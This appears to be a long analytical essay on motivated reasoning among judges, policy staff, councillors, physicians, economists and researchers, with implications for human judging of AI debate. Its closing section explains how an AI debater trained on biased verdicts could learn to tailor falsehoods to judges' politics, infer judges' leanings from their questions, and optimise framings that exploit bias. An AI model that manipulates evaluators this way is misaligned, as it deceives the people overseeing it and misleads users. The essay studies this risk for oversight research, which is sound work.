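On questions that divide people almost everywhere, developers may have to balance opposing groups instead of looking for neutral judges. When the figures in Lind and colleagues' study linked refugees to falling crime, nationally oriented Swedes were right 42 per cent of the time. The average judge on a panel split equally between nationally and globally oriented people would have been right 52 per cent of the time, which is better but still close to guessing.

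## Do professional judges resist it?

Developers who worry about partisan judges could recruit professional judges, who spend their careers hearing two sides argue and take an oath to be impartial. About three quarters of Americans nevertheless think politics influences these judges' rulings, according to polls cited in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016). The paper's experiment tested whether identity-protective cognition affects how professional judges interpret the law. It compared 253 sitting state judges with 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public.

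### Two cases with a switched party

All the participants imagined they were judges and ruled on two cases. Each case depended on an ambiguous law, and the researchers varied who was involved.

In the first case, a law banned "littering, disposing, or depositing any form of garbage, refuse, junk, or other debris" in wildlife reserves. The defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert reserve on the Mexican border, and the government wanted to fine them $500 per container. The defendants argued that they had not thrown the containers away, since they expected people to keep using them. The government replied that "junk" and "debris" cover any man-made object that does not belong in the habitat.

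Half of the participants read that the defendants were an immigrant-aid group that had left the water for people who might otherwise die of thirst while crossing the border illegally. The other half read that the defendants were construction workers who had left it to drink while they built a fence to keep such people out. The ruling should be the same in both versions, because the law concerns what the defendants did with the containers, and both groups left them unattended for later use. However, a fine for the aid group would suit hierarchical individualists, who tend to see illegal immigration as a threat, and a fine for the construction workers would suit egalitarian communitarians.

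In the second case, a police officer had warned his sister, who owned a family planning centre, that an activist from the other side of the abortion dispute had applied for a job there. It was a crime to "knowingly violate" a ban on disclosing confidential information from investigations. The officer admitted the leak but said he had not known about the ban. He was guilty if "knowingly" refers only to what he disclosed and to whom, but had a defence if it also refers to the ban. The US Supreme Court has interpreted similar laws both ways.

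In one version the centre gave out information on birth control and abortion, and in the other it was a religious centre that counselled women on alternatives to abortion. The type of centre has no bearing on what "knowingly" means. Kahan and colleagues expected egalitarian individualists to be more lenient toward an officer who had helped the pro-choice centre, and hierarchical communitarians to be more lenient toward one who had helped the pro-life centre.

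### Four predictions

The researchers compared four hypotheses:

- Universal vulnerability: professional judges and lawyers are as biased as everyone else.
- General immunity: legal training protects them on every subject.
- Domain-specific immunity: professional training protects judgment inside the profession's own field only.
- Acquired neutrality: only professional judges resist the bias, because they have practised being impartial.

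To see whether any resistance extended beyond the law, participants also rated the seriousness of various risks, including global warming and legalising marijuana.

The argument for domain-specific immunity comes from research on expertise. Strong chess players win more by recognising promising positions, having seen thousands like them, than by calculating further ahead. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn thought that lawyers learn to recognise types of case in a similar way, and called this ability "situation sense". A lawyer who reads about the water containers should notice a familiar problem about the scope of a word, and pay little attention to the border fence. This skill would not help her to judge the risks of climate change.

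Kahan and colleagues said that general immunity would be shocking, because legal training strengthens analytical reasoning and they believed that strong reasoners are more prone to identity-protective cognition. In an earlier sample, 250 state judges averaged 1.23 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a common measure of such reasoning, compared with about 0.65 for the general public. But most later studies of motivated numeracy found that skill does not increase the bias, so general immunity was more plausible than Kahan and colleagues assumed.

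### How the groups ruled

The table gives the percentage of people who ruled that the defendants or the officer had broken the law.

| Version | Worldview | Public | Law students | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid group's containers | Hierarchical individualist | 77 | 63 | 40 |
| Aid group's containers | Egalitarian communitarian | 52 | 43 | 33 |
| Fence builders' containers | Hierarchical individualist | 41 | 36 | 33 |
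| Fence builders' containers | Egalitarian communitarian | 74 | 32 | 25 |
| Leak to pro-choice centre | Hierarchical communitarian | 53 | 78 | 83 |
| Leak to pro-choice centre | Egalitarian individualist | 52 | 65 | 88 |
| Leak to pro-life centre | Hierarchical communitarian | 39 | 63 | 82 |
| Leak to pro-life centre | Egalitarian individualist | 60 | 86 | 95 |

Among the public, hierarchical individualists were 36 percentage points more likely to rule against the aid group than against the fence builders, and egalitarian communitarians were 22 points more likely to do the reverse. The fence builders would stay near their containers and could collect them later, but this doesn't explain why the two groups favored opposite sides, because it would be a reason for everyone to treat the builders more leniently. Lawyers with either worldview were slightly harder on the aid workers.

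Clear majorities of professional judges ruled for the defendants in the container case and against the officer in the leak case, whichever version of each case they read. The small differences between judges with opposing worldviews did not follow the pattern that identity-protective cognition predicts.

The researchers then estimated how many percentage points more likely a person was to find a violation when that ruling suited their worldview. A negative number means people leaned slightly against their own side.

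| | Container case | Leak case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 (±9) | 16 (±9) | 22 (±6) |
| Law students | 8 (±20) | 15 (±18) | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | −1 (±22) | 5 (±19) | 2 (±14) |
| Professional judges | −6 (±20) | −5 (±14) | −5 (±12) |

The students' average fell between those of the public and the lawyers, as one would expect if people acquire the resistance gradually through training. But that average is too uncertain to distinguish the students from either group.

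On the risk questions, professional judges divided much as the public did. The researchers estimated from a statistical model that moderately committed hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians were about 1.4 standard deviations apart on environmental risks among the public, 1.1 among professional judges and 0.7 among lawyers. On a second scale, which covered marijuana, teenage pregnancy, terrorism and drug trafficking, hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists were closer together, but the gap was, if anything, wider among professional judges (0.4) than among the public (0.3). Kahan and colleagues concluded that the results fitted domain-specific immunity best.

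### How well does the experiment support domain-specific immunity?

The experiment gives good evidence that professional judges were less biased than the public on these two cases. The difference was 27 points, with a margin of error of 14. It is weaker evidence that the judges had no bias at all, since a bias of up to 7 points in favour of their own side would still fit the data.

Kahan and colleagues calculated that their result was 20 times as likely if professional judges had no bias as if they had a 10-point bias, and about three times as likely as if they had a 5-point bias. The first ratio is high partly because the estimated bias came out below zero, probably by chance. If it had been exactly zero, a similar calculation would have given a ratio of only about 4 to 1.

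The worldview measure was crude, and a crude measure can hide a real effect. The researchers used only four statements, two for each scale, to avoid putting professional judges off, and the two on individualism had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.64. However, the same four statements revealed a large bias among the public and clear divisions among professional judges over risk, so the crude measure is unlikely to be the main explanation.

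It is harder to know how well the volunteers represent their profession. About 200 of them answered invitations sent to people attending judicial conferences, and the rest had taken part in online lectures. The invitation said the study was about legal reasoning, so the professional judges who accepted may be unusually interested in reasoning well. They may also take extra care when they know researchers will examine their answers.

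The two cases may also have been too easy for experts. Between 82 and 95 per cent of lawyers in the groups above ruled against the police officer, so worldview could make little difference. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. A professional judge who thinks the law is clear has no such justification for ruling the other way, but she might be more biased in a case where good lawyers disagree.

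Both cases also concerned the meaning of a law, and the facts were not in dispute. In the protest experiment, by contrast, participants had to decide what had happened in a video. Trial judges often have to decide facts too, but the newer experiment did not test whether they do so impartially.

The study tested legal reasoning with an experiment but only surveyed participants' beliefs about risk, so its evidence about subjects outside the law is even weaker. Like the surveys of climate beliefs, the risk survey shows that beliefs differ by worldview, not that people weigh evidence differently. The study shows that legal training does not remove cultural divisions over risk, but it did not test whether a professional judge would misread a table of crime figures.

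### Evidence about the death penalty

An older experiment came closer to a debate about facts. Richard Redding and N. Dickon Reppucci (1999) gave professional judges and law students research on whether the death penalty deters crime. Participants decided whether a court should admit the research as evidence, and whether it should be decisive in ruling on whether the death penalty is constitutional. According to Kahan and colleagues, the students' politics influenced both decisions, while the judges' politics influenced only the second.

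Researchers disagree about what this experiment shows. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) cites it as one in which professional judges appeared to engage in motivated reasoning about social science. Kahan and colleagues object that the constitutionality of the death penalty depends on moral values as well as on deterrence, and that legal reasoning properly includes some of those values. A professional judge who already knew of good studies on the other side could also reasonably refuse to treat new ones as decisive.

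These objections are fair, but they don't settle the main question for AI debate. A debate judge mostly has to decide how much weight evidence deserves, and professional judges divided along political lines on that decision. Their impartiality about admitting evidence is less relevant, because both debaters will present their evidence anyway.

### Sympathy for one side

Professional judges may also favour a party for reasons that have little to do with their cultural group. Between 2008 and 2013, Wistrich and colleagues gave hypothetical cases to about 1,800 judges, mostly American, who were attending training programmes. Each judge read a randomly assigned version with either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic party, and answered anonymously without knowing what the researchers were studying.

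One case concerned a law allowing medical marijuana. Professional judges were more likely to accept a doctor's statement of medical need for a married accountant with three children than for an unemployed 19-year-old on probation for beating his former girlfriend. In another case, bankruptcy judges were more willing to cancel a student's credit card debt if she had spent the money on visiting her sick mother and buying her medicine than on a spring break holiday.

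The researchers concluded that feelings about the parties influence professional judges' decisions. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, they wrote that judging is apparently not "law all the way down", Elena Kagan's phrase for it at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) also found that legally irrelevant features of a case affected professional judges' rulings.

Kahan and colleagues doubt that the marijuana and credit card cases show this. The marijuana law required a serious or debilitating condition. The accountant had bone cancer that would probably kill him within a year, while the 19-year-old had occasional mild seizures that were not debilitating. The legal question in the credit card case was whether the student intended fraud, and her reasons for borrowing affect how believable her denial is. Anyone applying the law carefully might have ruled differently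 in the two versions of each case.

The legal scholar Terry Maroney is more persuaded. In *Why Choose?*, she considers the experiments strong evidence that liking or disliking a party can sway rulings that should depend only on the law, though she thinks the choice between emotion and reason is a false one. Kahan's criticism is convincing for the two cases he examines, since the versions differed in legally relevant ways. It does not settle the matter for the other four cases Wistrich and colleagues used, which included a drug search and a pollution dispute.

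Sympathy and identity protection also affect a panel differently. Wistrich and colleagues were surprised to find that professional judges with different politics did not react differently to the parties. Balancing a panel between liberals and conservatives helps only when the two groups lean in opposite directions. If a sympathetic story moves everyone the same way, a balanced panel is as vulnerable to it as any other. A debater who tells a moving story about a shooting victim could therefore influence a panel that developers had balanced on gun control.

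### What votes in real courts can add

Most research on professional judges' politics uses their actual decisions. Researchers compare votes with a measure of ideology, often the party of the president who appointed a federal judge, and usually find that ideology explains a statistically significant part of the differences in how judges vote. Unlike hypothetical cases, the disputes in these studies have real consequences.

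Kahan and colleagues describe two reasons for caution. The first is that parties rarely go to court if they can predict the result. Suppose professional judges of every political outlook would agree on 9,999 of 10,000 disputes, and the parties settle all of those. Researchers would see only the remaining one, and would greatly overestimate how often politics matters. They can also underestimate it, because parties who know that the local judges all lean the same way may settle the cases where that bias would have shown.

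The other problem is how researchers label decisions. They typically count a ruling for the prosecution as conservative and a ruling for the defendant as liberal. But some laws require professional judges to make value judgments. The main American competition law bans restraints of trade without fully defining them. Justice William Douglas thought it should keep economic power decentralised, while Robert Bork thought it should protect consumers. Their interpretations fitted their politics, but each was also an ordinary legal argument about the law's purpose.

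The first problem is less serious for someone designing AI debates. Developers would use debate for difficult questions on which people disagree, and the disputes that reach court are more like those than the disputes that settle. If professional judges divide by politics mainly on close cases, that is still a reason to worry about debate. The problem of values remains, though, since a vote on the purpose of competition law is weak evidence of how someone would read crime figures.

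In observational studies of American federal appeals courts, which usually decide cases in panels of three, the influence of a judge's ideology varies with who else is on the panel. This suggests that members of a mixed panel might change how they decide, as well as balancing out each other's votes. Wistrich and colleagues also cite research in which conservative judges with daughters decided cases on gender issues differently from conservative judges with sons. Since parents rarely choose the sex of a child, this is better evidence of a personal influence than an ordinary correlation. It does not show whether the influence came from sympathy, new information or something else.

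### Would a professional judge be a better judge of AI debate?

The 2016 experiment gives developers a reason to use people with legal training to judge debates about the law. They might not need professional judges, because the estimates for professional judges and lawyers differed by only 8 points, with a margin of error of 19 points, and lawyers are easier to recruit. Lawyers would suit a debate about whether a contract allows one side to withdraw, even if the companies involved were politically controversial.

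The debate between Alice and Bob about handgun bans differs from the two legal cases because no legal rule determines whether such bans lower crime, and a legal career does not give someone a stock of similar statistical problems to recognise. If judges' immunity is domain-specific, a professional judge who dislikes gun control would be about as prone to identity-protective cognition as other people when Alice presents evidence for a ban. Her experience might still help, because she is used to waiting for the second side before deciding and to explaining her decision in writing. Neither the risk survey nor the two legal cases measured whether these habits make people fairer about evidence outside the law.

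Researchers could test this by giving professional judges the handgun problem from the numeracy experiment. They could also use transcripts of AI debates in which equally strong evidence sometimes supports a ban and sometimes counts against it. If professional judges made fewer partisan errors than equally numerate people without legal training, developers would have a reason to recruit them for debates on other subjects.

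Impartial verdicts may not be enough to earn public trust. Kahan and colleagues argue that people without legal training cannot easily recognise a neutral ruling, and are likely to see bias when a decision goes against their group. In the container case, most professional judges sided with the defendants in both versions, but 77 per cent of hierarchical individualists among the public ruled against the aid group. Many of them would probably regard the judges' ruling as political. People could also suspect political bias in an AI system trained on expert judges' verdicts.

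## Do scientists, doctors and policy specialists resist it?

Domain-specific immunity best explained the results of the experiment on sitting judges. If it also holds in other professions, economists should be impartial about economics and doctors about medicine, even if both are as partisan as anyone else on other subjects. Developers could then recruit doctors to judge a debate about a drug and economists to judge one about a tax. The most useful evidence on this comes from professionals who face politically charged questions in their own field.

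### Development officials and the minimum wage

In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and of DfID, the British government department that then managed foreign aid. They interpret evidence about policies for a living, and both employers require them to be impartial. The staff averaged 1.75 out of 3 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, well above the earlier sample of state judges, who averaged 1.23.

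Each person saw either the skin cream problem from the numeracy experiment or a problem about the minimum wage that used the same four counts. The fictional wage study compared places that had raised their minimum wage with places that had not, and counted how many in each group had rising or falling incomes among their poorest 40 per cent. Staff answered the skin cream problem correctly 65 per cent of the time and the minimum wage problem 45 per cent of the time.

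That 20-point drop is a poor measure of political bias. Bias should help people who like the correct answer as well as hurt people who dislike it, so it need not lower the average, and the wage problem may just have been more confusing. A better measure compares staff by their views on income inequality, which they rated from 1 (incomes should be more equal) to 10 (larger differences are needed as incentives). When the figures showed that a higher minimum wage reduced poor people's incomes, the model's estimates put accuracy about 13 percentage points lower at the egalitarian end of the scale than at the other end. When the figures showed that it raised those incomes, accuracy was about 14 points higher at the egalitarian end. Most staff were nearer the middle of the scale, so the typical difference was smaller.

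Some of these officials do daily work closely related to the minimum wage, but those who specialised in poverty were no more accurate than their colleagues. Those with economics degrees were about 7 points more accurate on both problems, so their accuracy dropped just as much when the subject changed from skin cream to wages. This is only indirect evidence against the idea that experts are immune to bias in their own field, because it concerns the drop in accuracy and not the influence of ideology.

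Banuri and colleagues also tested whether discussion helped. At a staff retreat, 81 DfID economists answered one version of the wage problem alone in the morning and again in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy rose by 12 per cent, but some may have improved just because they had already seen the problem. The gain was also smaller than one might hope. If half the economists had been right alone, and each pair had adopted the correct answer whenever either member knew it, about three quarters of the pairs would have been right.

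### Danish councillors

Danish city councils run schools, roads and care for elderly people, and their members often decide whether a private company should provide a service. In late 2014, political scientists surveyed 954 of the country's 2,445 councillors. In one experiment, they showed councillors how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with two schools, and asked which school performed better. Answering correctly meant comparing satisfaction rates of 84 and 75 per cent. Another experiment used figures on road maintenance.

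When the table labelled the two suppliers A and B, about three quarters of councillors were right, and their views on privatisation made no difference. When it labelled them "public" and "private", the councillors whose views the figures supported most strongly were right 84 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 38 to 61 per cent for those whose views the figures contradicted most strongly. A sample of ordinary Danes showed a bias of similar size.

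The researchers also varied the amount of evidence, giving councillors one, three or five sets of figures on public and private rehabilitation centres. Each set covered a different injury, and all favoured the same centre by about the same margin. When the private centre did better, the gap between councillors with opposing views grew from 28 points with one set to 50 with five, mainly because councillors who liked the answer improved with extra evidence and those who disliked it hardly did. The gap grew by a similar amount when the public centre did better, but that result was not statistically significant. More evidence did not widen the gap among ordinary Danes.

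Christensen and Moynihan (2024) examined whether people are fairer when they have to justify their answers. They used figures on two suppliers of elderly care and told some participants in advance that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers among participants with the strongest views.

| | Answer most discordant | Answer most concordant | Gap |
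|---|---|---|---|
| Public, no justification | 32 | 83 | 51 |
| Public, justification | 47 | 81 | 34 |
| Councillors, no justification | 57 | 92 | 35 |
| Councillors, justification | 44 | 98 | 54 |

Having to justify an answer made councillors more biased. It seemed to make the public less biased, although the evidence for this was weak (*p* = 0.09). In a separate experiment, both groups spent longer studying the figures when they had to give reasons, so a lack of effort does not explain the councillors' bias. The increase in bias came from councillors who had held office for at least five years. When the figures were unwelcome, these councillors more often based their arguments on other considerations, such as staff training. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn to treat a request for reasons as a demand to defend their position.

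Both Danish studies invited every councillor at about the same time, so many of the same people probably took part in both, and the results are not fully independent. The studies show that people can know a field well and still interpret its figures in a partisan way. But voters elect councillors to take sides, so the finding may not apply to professionals whose job is to be accurate.

### Doctors

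Medicine is a better test, because a doctor's job is to help the patient whatever the politics of the treatment. Hersh and Goldenberg (2016), in *Democratic and Republican physicians provide different care on politicized health issues*, examined whether party affiliation predicts doctors' decisions. According to ScienceBlog, they used voter registration records to find the party of more than 20,000 primary care doctors in 29 American states. They asked a sample of Democrats and Republicans to assess nine fictional patients, three of whose cases involved politicized health issues.

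HealthDay (2016) reported that Democratic and Republican doctors agreed about problems such as depression, alcohol abuse and obesity. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about marijuana use and abortion, while Democrats were more concerned about firearms. The doctors also differed in the treatment they would offer. Differences between their patients probably don't explain these results, because the researchers deliberately included Democrats and Republicans who worked in the same practices (Infectious Disease News, 2016).

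These results show that politics affects doctors' decisions in their own field, but not that doctors misread medical evidence. How seriously doctors take a patient's past abortions may depend on their moral views, and the study had no correct answer to compare their judgments with.

*The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople in the United States*, by Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), deals with facts instead. It compares 410 critical care physicians with 882 members of the public. Political ideology predicted the physicians' answers on eight of ten measures, including how well they thought various treatments worked. On average, physicians at opposite ends of the seven-point ideology scale were about 0.8 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.2 for the public. These figures assume that opinion changes evenly along the scale, which was not quite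 true of the physicians, because liberals and moderates mostly agreed and conservatives differed from both.

Conservative physicians were about five times as likely as other physicians to say they would give a hypothetical COVID-19 patient hydroxychloroquine. The effect size that Levin and colleagues report implies rates of roughly 10 per cent and 2 per cent, so the great majority of conservative physicians would not have prescribed it either.

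Part of the division seems to come from what physicians hear outside work. Those who preferred Fox News differed from their colleagues on most measures, and accounting for news preferences reduced the estimated effect of ideology on those measures by about 28 per cent. Liberal and conservative physicians did not differ in how they reported following scientific research.

In another part of the study, participants read about a large trial in which ivermectin, a drug that some conservatives had promoted, failed to help patients with COVID-19. Half saw the drug's name, and the others saw the invented label "GL-22". Conservatives and liberals disagreed more about the trial's quality when they knew the drug was ivermectin, with conservatives rating the trial less informative and its authors more likely to be biased. This difference was clear for physicians and the public combined, but the results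 for physicians alone were inconclusive and suggested a smaller effect. A physician who already believed ivermectin worked would also have had some reason to doubt the trial.

This is probably the strongest evidence that experts are not immune in their own field, since which drugs to give a dying patient is one of the most central questions in critical care. It is also evidence that expertise reduces the effect, because the physicians were about a third less polarized than the public.

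### Economists

Economists often say that they judge an argument by its content. *Who said or what said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2023) tested this with 2,425 economists in 19 countries, nearly all of whom had doctorates. They rated how far they agreed with 15 statements on subjects such as inequality and intellectual property. Each statement was shown to some economists with the name of a mainstream author, to others with the name of someone outside or less close to the mainstream, and to a third group with no name. One statement was attributed to either Angus Deaton or Thomas Piketty, and another to either Friedrich Hayek or Sigmund Freud.

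Replacing the mainstream name with the other name reduced agreement by 22 per cent of a standard deviation, and removing the name reduced it by 35 per cent. Yet 82 per cent of the participants said that people should consider only the content of a statement. In an earlier version of the paper, Javdani and Chang (2019) reported that the names affected economists who specialised in the relevant area about as much as other economists.

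Javdani and Chang conclude that economists show both ideological bias and deference to authority. Deference explains the average ratings better. If economists had marked statements down because they disliked the author's ideas, they should have rated statements with a less mainstream name lower than statements with no name, but they rated them higher. The group without names had read that the names were left out so that they would judge only the content, which may have made them more critical. Ideology still played some part, because the effect of changing the names depended on the economist's own politics.

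It can also be reasonable to trust a statement more because a respected economist made it, particularly if the statement is vague and the economist's other work clarifies it. The experiment therefore shows that economists misdescribe how they evaluate claims, but not how often relying on the source leads them to the wrong conclusion.

Javdani and Chang describe work by Jelveh and colleagues on American economists' published results. The researchers estimated the economists' politics from their political donations, petitions and choice of words, and found that it correlated with the numbers they reported on policy questions, such as how strongly people respond to taxes. Banuri and colleagues point out that the researchers estimated each economist's politics from papers written before the result they compared it with, so that result could not have shaped the estimate. But an economist who found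 early on that taxes discourage work might have become more conservative because of it, and might then have found the same thing again.

### Researchers with the same data

Economists can honestly reach different results because they study different data. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, ruled out this explanation by examining 158 researchers in 71 teams who had all received the same data and been asked whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand.

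The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. In the working paper, Borjas and Breznau reported that teams in favour of immigration found more positive effects of immigration on support for social programmes, and teams against it found more negative ones. They argued that the difference came from how the teams designed their analyses. If so, researchers could have reached a welcome result through their choice of methods, without falsifying anything.

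The finding may not hold. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced the published numbers but found that they depended on a coding error, which had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. The association was not robust once they corrected the error.

The experiment does not settle whether researchers' politics affect their results. The evidence that they do is weak because it depends on four teams out of 71. But the experiment does not show that researchers are impartial either. Borjas and Breznau wrote in City Journal that fewer than one in ten of the researchers wanted stricter immigration laws, while half wanted to relax them. At most 15 people were therefore on the restrictive side, too few for a reliable comparison.

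### Why might one profession resist and another not?

These studies used different tasks, so their results cannot show which professions resist the bias better. But they suggest some conditions under which expertise is more likely to help.

A judge has less room to favour a preferred answer when experts agree on a method than when they accept several. Lawyers learn similar ways of interpreting a statute, and most reached the same ruling in the two legal cases whatever their worldview. There is also an agreed way to read a two-by-two table, which may be why officials with economics degrees did better on both problems. But there is no agreed way to estimate the effect of immigration on public opinion, as the 1,253 models show.

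Feedback helps only if it reveals mistakes. A chess player who misjudges a position soon loses the game. A physician who gives a patient ivermectin sees the result within weeks, but if the patient recovers, she cannot tell whether he would have recovered anyway. Development officials may wait years to learn whether a policy worked, and other events will have affected the result by then. People can also receive feedback about the bias itself. Banuri and colleagues cite research finding that basketball referees' bias in favour of their own racial group disappeared after the media reported a study of it.

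The effect of accountability to peers depends on what the peers reward. In the immigration project, researchers assessed each other's methods, and teams with strong views for or against immigration received lower scores. If this holds up, peer review can detect questionable choices even in a field where most people share a political outlook. But Banuri and colleagues observe that policy staff are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers. A profession can also be a group with its own beliefs to protect, and its members can punish an unwelcome result. The economist David Card, whose work suggested that raising the minimum wage had little effect on employment, later stopped studying the subject, partly because he had lost friends over it. According to an interview that Javdani and Chang quote, some of them saw the work as a betrayal of economics.

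Political division within a profession also matters, but it is not decisive. American judges disagree about politics, but the two legal cases did not divide them. Division is more worrying when it extends to the profession's own questions, as it did with COVID-19 drugs. Such division can develop over time. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Partisan Polarization Has Crept Into the Doctor’s Office* describes research in which Republican and Democratic physicians began to differ in the mid-2000s in how often they gave patients aggressive treatment of little benefit. A profession with almost no political disagreement has a different weakness, since its members may share an assumption that nobody is inclined to question.

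### What would developers gain from expert judges?

Experts should make fewer ordinary mistakes, which would help even if they were as partisan as anyone else. In the debate between Alice and Bob about handgun bans, a criminologist would know to compare rates and could tell whether Alice had a good reason to say that Bob's cities were not comparable.

Experts may also be somewhat less partisan inside their field, as the physicians were, but their remaining bias can be larger than their gain in skill. Among the development officials, those with an economics degree were about 7 points more accurate, while accuracy differed by 13 or 14 points between the two ends of the ideology scale. A less skilled judge who liked the correct answer could therefore do as well as an economist who disliked it. A high level of general education is even less reassuring, since the officials were well educated and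 still read the wage figures in line with their politics.

Expertise protects least against a bias that most of a profession shares. If developers chose 11 immigration researchers at random from a field with the same mix of opinions as the teams in Borjas and Breznau's study, there would be at least a 31 per cent chance that none of them wanted stricter laws. Developers who want experts from both sides would have to seek out the minority, and in a small field there may be few to choose from.

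## How could training to win lead an AI debater to exploit the bias?

When a judge's verdict is used for training, the debaters learn from it, so a bias in her verdicts can change how they argue in later debates. Over many debates, they may come to rely on judges' group loyalties, even if nobody intends this.

### From verdicts to rewards

Suppose the crime figures in the handgun debate count against a ban, so Bob is right and Alice is wrong, and suppose the judge favours gun control. Training then works like this:

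1. The judge sides with Alice more often than she would if the same figures were about skin cream.
2. Each win earns Alice a reward and costs Bob the same amount.
3. Training makes the debaters more likely to argue as they did in debates they won, and less likely to argue as they did in debates they lost.
4. The adjusted debaters hold more debates, and the process repeats.

None of these steps depends on why an argument won. Suppose Alice wins 50 per cent of debates when she opens with only the figures, and 53 per cent when she adds a remark that supporters of gun control like to hear. After 100 debates of each kind, the three-point difference would be indistinguishable from chance. After 10,000 of each, it would be more than four times its standard error, and training would have made the remark more common.

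Alice can learn this without any concept of a political party or any wish to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that a system trained on human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people say are best. It says such a system could behave misleadingly, for example by learning to express policy arguments in coded racial language because this sounds more convincing.

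*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do research, training on human approval concentrates their errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if a system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). In the handgun debate, a judge who favours gun control will catch more of the false claims against a ban than of the false claims for one. Training would therefore remove more of the false claims against a ban and leave more of those for it.

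People are too slow to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. Such a model can smooth out a judge's occasional mistakes, but it will learn a consistent bias because that bias is part of the verdicts it is trained to predict. Developers can test the model by comparing its verdicts with people's on the same debates, but a model that had copied the people's bias exactly would pass.

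After training, the system may still give users answers shaped by the judges' bias, with no opposing debater to challenge them.

### When does a false answer earn more than a true one?

This depends on how accurate the judges are and how many of them dislike the truth. Let *s* be the share of judges for whom the truth is discordant. If judges are right with probability *c* when the truth is concordant and *d* when it is discordant, the truthful debater wins with probability:

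(1 − *s*) × *c* + *s* × *d*

The table shows this calculation for two invented levels of accuracy, using the gap of 9.3 percentage points that Stagnaro and colleagues measured with tables of figures. The last two rows show how often a majority vote of 11 judges from the same side would be right if the judges decided independently.

| Who judges | Accuracy of 58% or 48.7% | Accuracy of 70% or 60.7% |
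|---|---|---|
| One judge, truth concordant for all (*s* = 0) | 58% | 70% |
| One judge, truth discordant for half (*s* = 0.5) | 53% | 65% |
| One judge, truth discordant for 86% (*s* = 0.86) | 50% | 62% |
| One judge, truth discordant for all (*s* = 1) | 48.7% | 60.7% |
| Eleven judges, truth concordant for all | 71% | 92% |
| Eleven judges, truth discordant for all | 46% | 77% |

With the less accurate judges, the false answer wins more often when the truth is discordant for more than about 86 per cent of them (0.08 ÷ 0.093). The true answer wins more often with the more accurate judges, however many find it discordant, because even those who do are right 60.7 per cent of the time.

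The false answer's advantage in the first case is small, but training can turn it into a large difference in behaviour. If a false answer wins 51.3 per cent of the time, a debater that maximises its reward will give that answer every time. When debaters choose their own answers and the truth loses more often than it wins, each does better with the falsehood whatever the other does. Both would then open with the falsehood, and neither would argue for the truth.

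The threshold of 86 per cent holds only if the debater does not know who is judging. If the debater can tell that a judge favours gun control, *s* is effectively 1 for that debate. It could then tell the truth to judges who will like it and the falsehood to judges who won't, even if the pool is evenly split.

A judge's questions may reveal which side she is on, and a debater trained to win could exploit that. Developers could forbid questions, but honest debaters need them to find out what the judge has misunderstood. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate about computer science in which the judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and believed the lying debater. The honest debater did not know what she was thinking, so did not correct her. The organisers let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate.

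Voting helps the more accurate judges whether or not they like the truth, but it also widens the accuracy gap between those who like it and those who don't from 9 points to 15. For the less accurate judges, the gap grows to 24 points, and those who dislike the truth do slightly worse as a group than alone. Larger panels of these judges do even worse, and a majority vote of 101 would be right only about 40 per cent of the time.

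Even the more accurate judges reward truthful answers unequally. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a truthful answer earns 0.40 on average when the judges like it and 0.21 when they do not. The opposite falsehood is still not worth arguing, but some other answer might be. Alice could say that the evidence on handgun bans is mixed, which supporters of gun control would accept more easily than Bob's true answer that bans fail. If her answer beats his more than half the time, training will favour it. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. The rule is sensible, but a biased judge may accept a weak justification when the alternative is a conclusion she dislikes.

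### Why the measured gap is not a limit

The levels of 58 and 70 per cent are illustrative, but the 9.3-point gap was measured. It comes from tables that researchers wrote once and did not adjust to mislead anyone, whereas a debater in training can try many ways of presenting the same case and keep those that work best.

If judges are right 70 per cent of the time when they like the truth, the gap has to exceed 20 points before a falsehood wins more than half the time with judges who dislike the truth. If Alice can present her case in 100 ways, and the gaps follow a bell curve with an average of 9.3 points and a standard deviation of 5, the largest gap would typically be about 22 points. Those judges would then be right only 48 per cent of the time, and the answer that looked safe in the table would no longer be safe. Nobody has measured the spread I assumed for Alice's presentations, but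 it need not be extreme to matter. Kahan and colleagues estimated gaps of 25 to 45 points on handguns without any optimisation.

Bob is also searching, and he may find presentations that narrow the gap. A test of judges therefore needs debaters who have already practised against them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that an experiment with randomly chosen debaters might suggest that honesty wins, even though more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. Human stand-ins for AI debaters can also lead researchers to overestimate how often honesty wins if they are reluctant to lie or bad at it.

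### Errors that do not average out

Judges also make mistakes unrelated to their group, because they are tired or misread a number. Such errors slow training but do not change which answer it favours. If the correct answer would win 70 per cent of the time and a random fifth of the verdicts were reversed, it would still win 62 per cent. Developers could make up for the weaker signal by running more debates.

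Systematic judge error, by contrast, can push the win rate of the truthful side below 50 per cent, and training on more debates then more reliably teaches the AI to argue for the false side. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight.

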